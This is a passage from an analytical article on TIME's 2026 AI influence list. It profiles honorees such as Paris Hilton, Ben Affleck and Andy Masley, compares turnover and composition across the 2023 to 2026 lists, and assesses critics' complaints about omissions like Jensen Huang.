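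Meehan doesn't control what Wikipedia's articles contain, because volunteers write the content rules, including those on AI-generated text. In June 2025, before she took over, the foundation paused a trial of AI-written summaries within days because editors objected strongly. She may influence how much AI companies pay toward Wikipedia's upkeep, but developers had trained on Wikipedia for years without her permission and could continue to do so.

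Doreen Bogdan-Martin heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose member governments make binding rules on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The ITU also publishes technical standards, such as those for video compression, which companies follow voluntarily unless national law makes them mandatory. It has no power to license an AI model or stop a training run.

As secretary-general, she can propose work and bring governments together, but the members decide. A standard for labeling AI-generated video could matter a lot if phone makers and social networks adopted it. The ITU would have firmer authority over data centers in orbit. Elon Musk said after the midterms that these were "looking pretty appealing right now", and his satellites would need radio frequencies that governments coordinate through the ITU.

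### Three filmmakers and AI

Gordon-Levitt and other film professionals launched the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025, with more than 500 supporters. The coalition accepts some uses of AI, but it wants developers to get consent and pay for the work they train on, studios to protect jobs, and both to prevent deepfakes and keep people at the center of creative work.

These demands overlap heavily with those of the actors' union, but the coalition can't call a strike or take a studio to arbitration. It includes directors and producers, though, who sit on the employers' side of many negotiations. If enough of them refused to work with an AI tool trained on films without permission, studios would have trouble using it on their best projects. No studio contract or law has clearly resulted from the coalition's work so far. The protections actors won in 2026 came from their union, which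 had already struck over AI in 2023.

Ben Affleck has tried to build an AI tool that filmmakers might accept. In 2022 he founded InterPositive, which makes AI software for post-production, the work on a film after shooting. His team filmed its own training material on a soundstage. The software also learns from each new production's footage, so it can adjust the lighting or fill in a missing shot. Affleck has said that AI is good at imitation and bad at writing anything original, so he uses it for expensive technical work.

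Netflix bought the company in March 2026 and made Affleck an adviser. Netflix had already used generative AI for a scene in the series *El Eternauta*, so it would have adopted such tools without him. But he may have changed which tools it uses and what they learn from. If so, he has advanced the coalition's demand for consent more than a statement of principles could, at least inside one large studio. But cheaper post-production could also put visual effects artists out of work, which the coalition wants to prevent.

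Coerte Voorhees has used AI more controversially, to create Val Kilmer's performance in the film *As Deep as the Grave*. Voorhees had cast Kilmer, but the actor became too ill to shoot his scenes and died in 2025. Kilmer's daughter supported the use of AI, and his estate was paid. Because the performance is a digital replica of a real actor, it falls under different rules from those for a wholly invented performer.

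His example may encourage other producers if audiences like the film, or discourage them if audiences find it distasteful. But the technique and the consent rules existed before he used them, and larger studios were certain to try something similar. TIME lists Affleck and Voorhees as Innovators, though the label fits Affleck better.

### Paris Hilton and the DEFIANCE Act

Hilton is campaigning for the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. In *Taking down my deepfakes isn’t enough*, Hilton (2026) writes that she has found more than 105,000 such deepfakes of herself online, of which more than 74,000 are now gone. About 30% are still up, even though she is wealthy and has professional help. She argues that the law should put the burden on the people who make and share the images, because victims now have to find each one and ask for its removal.

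Her record with Congress is the best argument for including her. She spent years campaigning against abuse in residential programs for troubled teenagers, which she had suffered herself, and Congress passed a law on the subject in December 2024. The law mostly orders studies, but few celebrities have helped pass any federal law.

Publicity might also help the DEFIANCE Act get a House vote. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, but it has stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Hardly anyone opposes such a bill in public, so its sponsors probably need House leaders to schedule a vote more than they need to change minds. Those leaders have limited time and many requests, and a famous victim who keeps returning with reporters makes it more embarrassing for them to do nothing.

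But Hilton can't take credit for the Senate's 2026 vote, which came before she appeared at the Capitol to support the bill. The Senate had already passed an earlier version in July 2024, and a scandal over sexualized images made with Musk's chatbot Grok had just made the problem urgent. In the House, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the effort with the Republican Laurel Lee, is a victim of deepfakes and can draw plenty of attention. The House still hasn't voted, ten months after Hilton's first visit.

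Hilton also has a business interest. She is chief advocacy officer of Loti, the company that found her deepfakes, and it is launching an app to help consumers find deepfakes of themselves. A right to sue would give people another reason to search for them. This doesn't make her account of the harm less credible, but Loti sells a solution to the problem, so its numbers warrant some caution.

When TIME chose her, Hilton had a plausible way to influence one law but had not yet achieved any result on AI. The next few weeks will be a fairly good test of her influence. The House's Republican leaders have ignored the bill for most of a year, so if they allow a vote before it expires in January, her November visit probably helped. If a Democratic House passes a new version in 2027, the change of control will be the more likely explanation.

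### Hank Green and Andy Masley

Green and Masley mostly try to change what people believe about AI. Green, who has explained science on YouTube for well over a decade, has interviewed the AI safety researcher Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. He has also made a video about why estimates of AI's water use differ so widely. Some estimates include only the water that cools the computers, while others add the water that power stations use to generate their electricity.

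Explanations like these can inform a large audience, but no law, product or company decision seems to have resulted from Green's videos. His influence could still be considerable, though showing it would require something like a survey of viewers before and after they watched.

In 2025 Masley, a much less famous writer, corrected a claim in *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's widely read book about OpenAI. According to the book, a planned Google data center in Chile could use more than 1,000 times as much water as all the residents of the surrounding district. Google had sought permission to draw up to 169 liters a second, or about 14.6 million liters a day. If that were 1,000 times what the district's more than 80,000 residents used, each would have used less than a fifth of a liter a day.

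The comparison had confused liters with cubic meters, which are 1,000 times larger. Hao acknowledged and corrected the error. By then the book had been out for about six months and many reviewers had read it, so the mistake could easily have lasted much longer without Masley.

He argues more broadly that people shouldn't feel guilty about the environmental impact of using a chatbot. An ordinary question to ChatGPT uses roughly 0.3 watt-hours of electricity by common estimates. Someone who asks 100 questions a day uses 30 watt-hours, about 0.1% of an average American household's daily consumption. His argument is still a good one for simple questions. It applies less well to AI agents that work for hours, and it can't be used to judge whether a particular data center will strain a town's water supply or power grid.

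Voters don't seem to have adopted his view, given how they voted on data centers in November. Many may have had reasons he hasn't tried to refute, such as noise or higher electricity bills.

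## How the 2026 list differs from those of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Most of the 2026 honorees, including Paris Hilton, Hank Green and Andy Masley, weren't on TIME's 2023 or 2024 lists. TIME replaces the great majority of the names every year, which is more turnover than one would expect if the editors were measuring only influence.

### Comparing four lists by one rule

The comparison covers everyone on the 2023 and 2024 lists, 56 people from 2025, and the 73 confirmed honorees of 2026. The Leaders and Innovators categories are complete for all four years, so they allow the fairest comparison across the period. The same rules assign each person's occupation and country in every year, based on the position TIME printed at the time.

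TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI* has 97 entries in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Joint entries bring the 2023 and 2024 totals to 100 people. But Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman of Meta shared an entry in 2025, so that year's list seems to include at least 101 people, despite its title.

The categories aren't stable either. Dario Amodei was a Leader in 2023, a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader again afterward, though he ran Anthropic throughout. In 2024 TIME named only 15 Leaders but 37 Shapers, partly because it chose so many government officials that year. So a change of a few percentage points among the Leaders and Innovators may reflect only how the editors sorted people.

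### How many honorees had appeared before

At least 16 of the 2026 honorees had been on an earlier list.

| Lists they appeared on | Honorees |
|---|---|
| All four | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
| 2023, 2025 and 2026 | Elon Musk, Fei-Fei Li |
| 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Ilya Sutskever |
| 2023 and 2026 | Greg Brockman, Daniela Amodei, Lila Ibrahim, Jack Clark, Yann LeCun, Max Tegmark |
| 2024 and 2026 | Liang Rubo, Andrew Feldman, Mira Murati, Beth Barnes |
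| 2025 and 2026 | Ravi Kumar S |

Eleven of the 16 seem to have returned after missing the 2025 list. Some of them might have been among the 2025 Shapers and Thinkers whose names are unconfirmed, but probably not many. In 2025, 84 of the 100 names were new, so about 16 people had appeared before. Twelve of those are known, and none of them is among these eleven. If "new" meant new to the series, at most four of the eleven can have been on the 2025 list.

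Musk and Li were not on the 2024 list. Of the confirmed 2026 honorees, only Altman, Dario Amodei and Kumar have returned every year since they first appeared.

The number of former honorees whom TIME could bring back grows each year, but the number it does bring back has grown more slowly.

| List | Former honorees available | Returned | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 9 | 91 |
| 2025 | 191 | 16 | 84 |
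| 2026 | About 275 | At least 16 | At most 84 |

The share of new names in 2026 depends on how many of the 27 unconfirmed honorees had appeared on an earlier list. It would be the same as in 2025 if none had, and 79% if five had. So the 2026 list probably has no more newcomers than the 2025 list, despite complaints about who was missing.

Is this a lot of turnover? Suppose that the editors drew 100 names at random each year from a pool of N equally influential people. The expected number of repeats from one year to the next would be:

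expected repeats = 100 × 100 / N

A pool of 500 people would produce 20 repeats. The pool would have to contain about 1,100 people to produce only nine, the number TIME had in 2024, but in 2023 the editors chose from hundreds of nominations. The formula also assumes that everyone in the pool has the same chance of being picked. If some people are far more influential than others, an accurate list should repeat them even more often. Nine repeats is therefore hard to explain unless the editors were avoiding names they had already used.

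### Company heads, suppliers and Chinese honorees

| Leaders and Innovators | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 48 | 40 | 48 | 51 |
| Company heads | 27 (56%) | 27 (68%) | 35 (73%) | 38 (75%) |
| Suppliers of chips or computing | 2 (4%) | 6 (15%) | 6 (13%) | 9 (18%) |
| Artists and media figures | 9 (19%) | 2 (5%) | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) |
| Academics | 1 (2%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
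| From organizations in China | 2 (4%) | 3 (8%) | 4 (8%) | 8 (16%) |
| Women and nonbinary people | 17 (35%) | 8 (20%) | 11 (23%) | 11 (22%) |

The share of company heads rose from 56% to 75%, but much of that rise came from TIME listing fewer artists after 2023. Excluding artists, the share rose from 69% to 78%. The first list's Innovators included the musicians Grimes and Holly Herndon, the filmmaker Lilly Wachowski, and *Black Mirror* creator Charlie Brooker. They are precedents for Ben Affleck's place among the Innovators, which some people see as a sign of decline.

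Daily Tribune reports that the first list, in 2023, had 43 corporate leaders and founders. This can't be compared directly with the 44 company heads already confirmed for 2026, because the 43 evidently include people who founded charities and campaign groups. About 45 of the 2023 honorees had "CEO" or "founder" in their printed title, including Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. At least 47 of the 2026 honorees meet the same loose test, and the 27 unconfirmed names could add many more. Company heads have probably gained ground on the full list too, but a count of 47 would be only a very small gain.

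The number of women and nonbinary people on the list fell from 41 in 2023 to about 30 in 2024, counting by the pronouns that honorees use in public. Daily Tribune also reported 41 for 2023. One reason for the drop is that TIME's first group of Thinkers included many women who study the harms of AI, such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Deborah Raji. None of those four returned in 2024, and none is among the confirmed honorees of 2026.

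Academics also lost most of their places in 2024. About 14 people on the full 2023 list worked mainly at universities or research institutes, including Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton doctoral student. The 2024 list had between five and seven, depending on whether one counts professors whom TIME described as an author or an inventor. At least five academics made the 2025 list. MIT RAISE (2025) names three from MIT, Priya Donti, Regina Barzilay and Cynthia Breazeal. The list also included Mitesh Khapra of IIT Madras and the economist Anton Korinek, whose selection Perez (2025) reported in *UVA Darden’s Anton Korinek Named to TIME’s List of Most Influential People*. Only three academics are confirmed for 2026, but most would be among the Thinkers, where many names are still unconfirmed.

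The State of AI contrasts the suppliers among the 2026 Leaders with the 2023 Leaders, whom it describes as "mostly lab founders and academics". That description is correct about the founders, but TIME listed none of the 2023 Leaders under a university post, although several had been professors. It also listed four investors, including Reid Hoffman and Marc Andreessen.

The clearest change in 2026 is the increase in honorees from Chinese organizations. Eight of the 51 Leaders and Innovators work for organizations based in China, twice as many as the year before. In 2023 there were only two, Robin Li of the search company Baidu and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. 凤凰网 reported that honorees of Chinese descent fell from 13 to 11, but its 2025 total included Jensen Huang, who runs an American company, and C.C. Wei, who runs a Taiwanese one. Neither is on the 2026 list, which lowers the count by descent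 but doesn't affect the number from Chinese organizations.

The number of campaigners on the list hasn't clearly risen or fallen. By a fairly strict count, the 2023 and 2024 lists each had about seven, including Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Francesca Mani, a teenager who campaigns against deepfakes. Three are confirmed for 2026, but the actual number could easily be as high as before.

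### Who is missing

Seven absences attracted most of the attention in 2026 or stand out from the earlier lists.

| Person | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lisa Su, AMD | No | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C.C. Wei, TSMC | No | Yes | Yes | No |
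| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | No | No | Yes | No |

Huang's absence is the real break with the past, since he had been on every earlier list. (He is missing from the names that Daily Tribune printed in 2023, but he does appear on TIME's own page for that year.)

By contrast, TIME had almost certainly dropped Su a year before anyone complained, since it named her an Innovator in 2024 but neither a Leader nor an Innovator in 2025. It had probably also dropped Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that year, as all three were Leaders in 2024 but in neither group in 2025. Tom's Hardware wrote that the 2026 edition had "churned out" these three and Zuckerberg, but only Zuckerberg's removal was clearly new.

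#### What the critics said

Tom's Hardware called the absence of Huang and Su inexplicable. It pointed out that Nvidia had just reported one of the largest quarterly earnings in American corporate history, and that the company's only honoree was its head of sustainability, Josh Parker. It also found Su's omission strange because TIME had honored her so often, including as its CEO of the Year for 2024.

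Musk and Altman are still on the list, and so is LeCun, one of the three researchers usually called the godfathers of AI. The Taiwanese news site NOWnews therefore exaggerated in its headline *AI教父們集體消失* (roughly "The AI godfathers have all disappeared"; NOWnews, 2026).

TIME's own awards make the criticism harder to dismiss. In December 2025, the magazine included Huang, Su, Zuckerberg and Hassabis among the eight "Architects of AI" on one of its Person of the Year covers, according to *TIME names ‘Architects of AI’ its Person of the Year*. Less than nine months later, none of them was on the AI list. It's very unlikely that all four went from being among the field's best representatives to being outside its top 100 in that time.

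TIME doesn't seem to have answered the criticism publicly. The closest thing to an answer is Jacobs's statement, when the list came out, that the aim was to choose people who represented and drove the year's main stories. That could justify leaving out someone whose story was no longer prominent, but it doesn't explain why TIME left out Huang in a year when data centers were one of the main stories and Nvidia's processors filled most of them.

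Similar complaints in 2024 were about Musk's omission. TweakTown's *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* objected that TIME had included Scarlett Johansson but not him, and blamed the editors' dislike of his politics. The article also wrongly said that Altman and Zuckerberg were missing from the list.

It had a fair point about Musk's influence, because xAI was then assembling one of the largest AI computing clusters in the world. Its political explanation looks weaker in hindsight. TIME put Musk back on the list in 2025, after he had spent months working for the Trump administration, when politically hostile editors would have had more reason to exclude him. His return also suggests that an omission may last only a year. If Huang returns in 2027, few people will take his absence from the 2026 list as a sign that he had lost influence.

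### Has influence moved from suppliers to application makers?

Вильтовский concludes from the absence of Huang, Zuckerberg, Son and the robot maker Wang Xingxing that influence over AI has shifted. On this view, supplying chips and computing mattered most while developers were racing to train their first large models, but the people who turn those models into products now matter more.

The 2026 list has nine suppliers, more than any earlier list, though it should have fewer if this were right. Only two of the 2023 Leaders and Innovators sold chips or computing, Huang and Sandra Rivera of Intel. The 2024 list had six, including Wei, Su, Feldman and Christophe Fouquet of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. The 2025 list had six, or eight counting Andy Jassy, whose company Amazon owns AWS, and Tareq Amin of the Saudi company Humain, which builds data centers as well as AI models.

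The difference between eight and nine is too small to show that suppliers became more influential in 2026, but there is no sign that they became less influential. Their big increase came in 2024.

Application makers haven't clearly gained places either. About ten of the Leaders and Innovators in 2026 are there mainly for products built on AI, including Daniel Nadler's medical tool, Winston Weinberg's legal assistant and Michael Truell's coding tool. The 2023 list also had about ten, including Alison Darcy of the mental health chatbot Woebot and Noam Shazeer of Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. The applications of 2026 make much more money, which may be what Вильтовский has noticed, but that doesn't explain why TIME would drop Huang while adding the heads of Broadcom, Micron and CoreWeave.

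### Does TIME prefer new names?

The other explanation is that the editors would rather introduce new people than repeat familiar ones. Jacobs comes close to saying this in the line under the headline of his 2026 letter, where he promises the best new additions. The turnover figures support this explanation, as does the fact that TIME often keeps a company or subject but picks a different person.

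| Company or subject | Earlier honoree | 2026 honoree |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Josh Parker |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei | He Tingbo |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis | Elizabeth Reid, Lila Ibrahim |
| Amazon's cloud business | Andy Jassy | Matt Garman |
| Contract chipmaking | C.C. Wei of TSMC | Liang Mong Song of SMIC |
| Chinese open-weight models | Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek | Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Zhang Peng of Zhipu |
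| Chinese humanoid robots | Wang Xingxing of Unitree | Deng Taihua of AgiBot |

Even before 2026, TIME was choosing different people from the same company in different years. It honored one co-founder of the voice company ElevenLabs in 2024 and the other in 2025. The model developer Cohere has had different honorees on at least three of the four lists: its chief executive in 2023, two of its researchers in 2024 and its chief AI officer, Joëlle Pineau, in 2026. Salesforce had a different executive on each of the first three lists, which is slightly awkward because its chief executive, Marc Benioff, also owns TIME.

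Replacing Ren with He may have made the list a better measure of influence, since she runs the part of Huawei that designs AI chips. Replacing Huang with Parker clearly made it a worse one, because Huang decides which customers and products Nvidia puts first, while Parker can mainly affect how much energy and water its products use. Parker's profile does include uncomfortable facts about Nvidia, such as that its suppliers' and customers' emissions tripled in two years. It may therefore be more informative than another profile of Huang would be, but the list is supposed to select people for their influence.

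The returning honorees are the main evidence that TIME does not strictly prefer new names. It kept Altman and Dario Amodei on the list, probably because their companies were too central to the year's news to leave out and nobody else could easily stand in for them. TIME still varied their entries. It listed Amodei alone in 2024 and 2025 but with his sister in 2023 and 2026, and it added Brockman and Mark Chen to Altman's entry.

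Several of the others returned with a new job. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and now has his own company. Murati and Sutskever have left OpenAI since their first listing to start rival developers. Li was a Stanford professor in 2023 and now runs World Labs. Ibrahim, previously chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, now works there on preparing society for AI. Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX. Huang, Zuckerberg, Son and Wei still run the same companies.

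But a new job can't be necessary for a repeat listing, since Clark, Tegmark, Feldman, Liang Rubo and Barnes returned in much the same roles as before. METR's work had become far better known since 2024, which could explain Barnes's second listing. Kumar's listing is harder to explain this way, because he held the same post in 2025 and the general argument for including him hadn't changed much.

The editors' interest in news stories explains some omissions better than a preference for new names does. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a major event for that year's list, but Moonshot and Zhipu attracted more attention in the following twelve months. Editors who start with the year's news would therefore be likely to choose Yang over Liang Wenfeng, even if they didn't care whether a name was new. Zuckerberg's case is similar. In the summer of 2025 he was offering researchers enormous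 pay to join a new superintelligence lab, and TIME honored both him and the two people he had put in charge of it. Nobody from Meta is among the confirmed honorees a year later.

The remaining absences are those of Huang and Wei. Developers still depended on both of their companies in 2026, and the shortage of computing power was one of the year's biggest stories. TIME most likely left them out because it had already profiled Huang three times and Wei twice, and preferred to cover the shortage through suppliers whom readers knew less well.

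Absence from the list is therefore much weaker evidence about a person's influence than inclusion. The editors judged that each honoree matters to at least some story about AI, but someone who isn't listed may lack influence or may have been on an earlier list.

### Are critics with institutions behind them new?

The State of AI argues that the skeptics of 2023 were researchers worrying in public, while those of 2026 have institutions behind them, such as the Senate for Bernie Sanders, a union federation for Liz Shuler, and a newspaper for A.G. Sulzberger.

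Many critics on the 2023 list were researchers. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were giving similar warnings. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell were better known for criticizing harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Several of them were influential without belonging to an institution that could force companies to act.

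But the first two lists also included plenty of people who did represent institutions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Anna Eshoo, Ted Lieu | Martin Heinrich, Scott Wiener | Bernie Sanders |
| Union leaders | Richard Mathenge | Becky Pringle, Meredith Stiehm, Mophat Okinyi, Kauna Malgwi | Liz Shuler |
| Regulators | Margrethe Vestager | Lina Khan, Thierry Breton, Sarah Cardell | None confirmed |
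| People fighting AI companies over copyright | Kelly McKernan | Matt Topic | A.G. Sulzberger |

Not all the politicians TIME chose were opponents of the industry, and Heinrich spent much of his time on funding AI research. Still, Vestager was an executive vice president of the European Commission, responsible for competition policy, while it was negotiating the EU's AI Act. The Commission could fine AI companies and write rules for them. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had much less power over those companies when TIME chose him, because the Democrats were in the minority.

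The union leaders on the 2024 list are an even better counterexample. Pringle led the National Education Association, the largest union in the United States, with about three million members. Stiehm's Writers Guild of America West had gone on strike in 2023 and negotiated limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts. Shuler's federation, by contrast, doesn't bargain with employers on its members' behalf.

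In two areas, unions and lawsuits, the critics have bigger institutions behind them than in 2023, though the biggest change for unions had already come by 2024. In 2023, Mathenge was helping to organize content moderators in Kenya, who screen disturbing material for technology companies, and their union was only a few months old. Shuler's federation has nearly 15 million members. McKernan, an illustrator, was suing the makers of image generators with two other artists, and couldn't have spent nearly as much on the case as The New York Times spends on its own.

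The demands of critics with political power have changed more. In 2023, Lieu proposed a commission to study how to regulate AI, and Eshoo wanted a public facility to give researchers more computing power. The honorees who wanted to stop or pause development that year led small organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and Tegmark's institute had organized an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

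In 2026 a senator is making a demand much like Yudkowsky's, with a bill and a cosponsor in the House. No member of Congress on the 2023 list was proposing anything so drastic. Tegmark is on the list again, so researchers are still represented.
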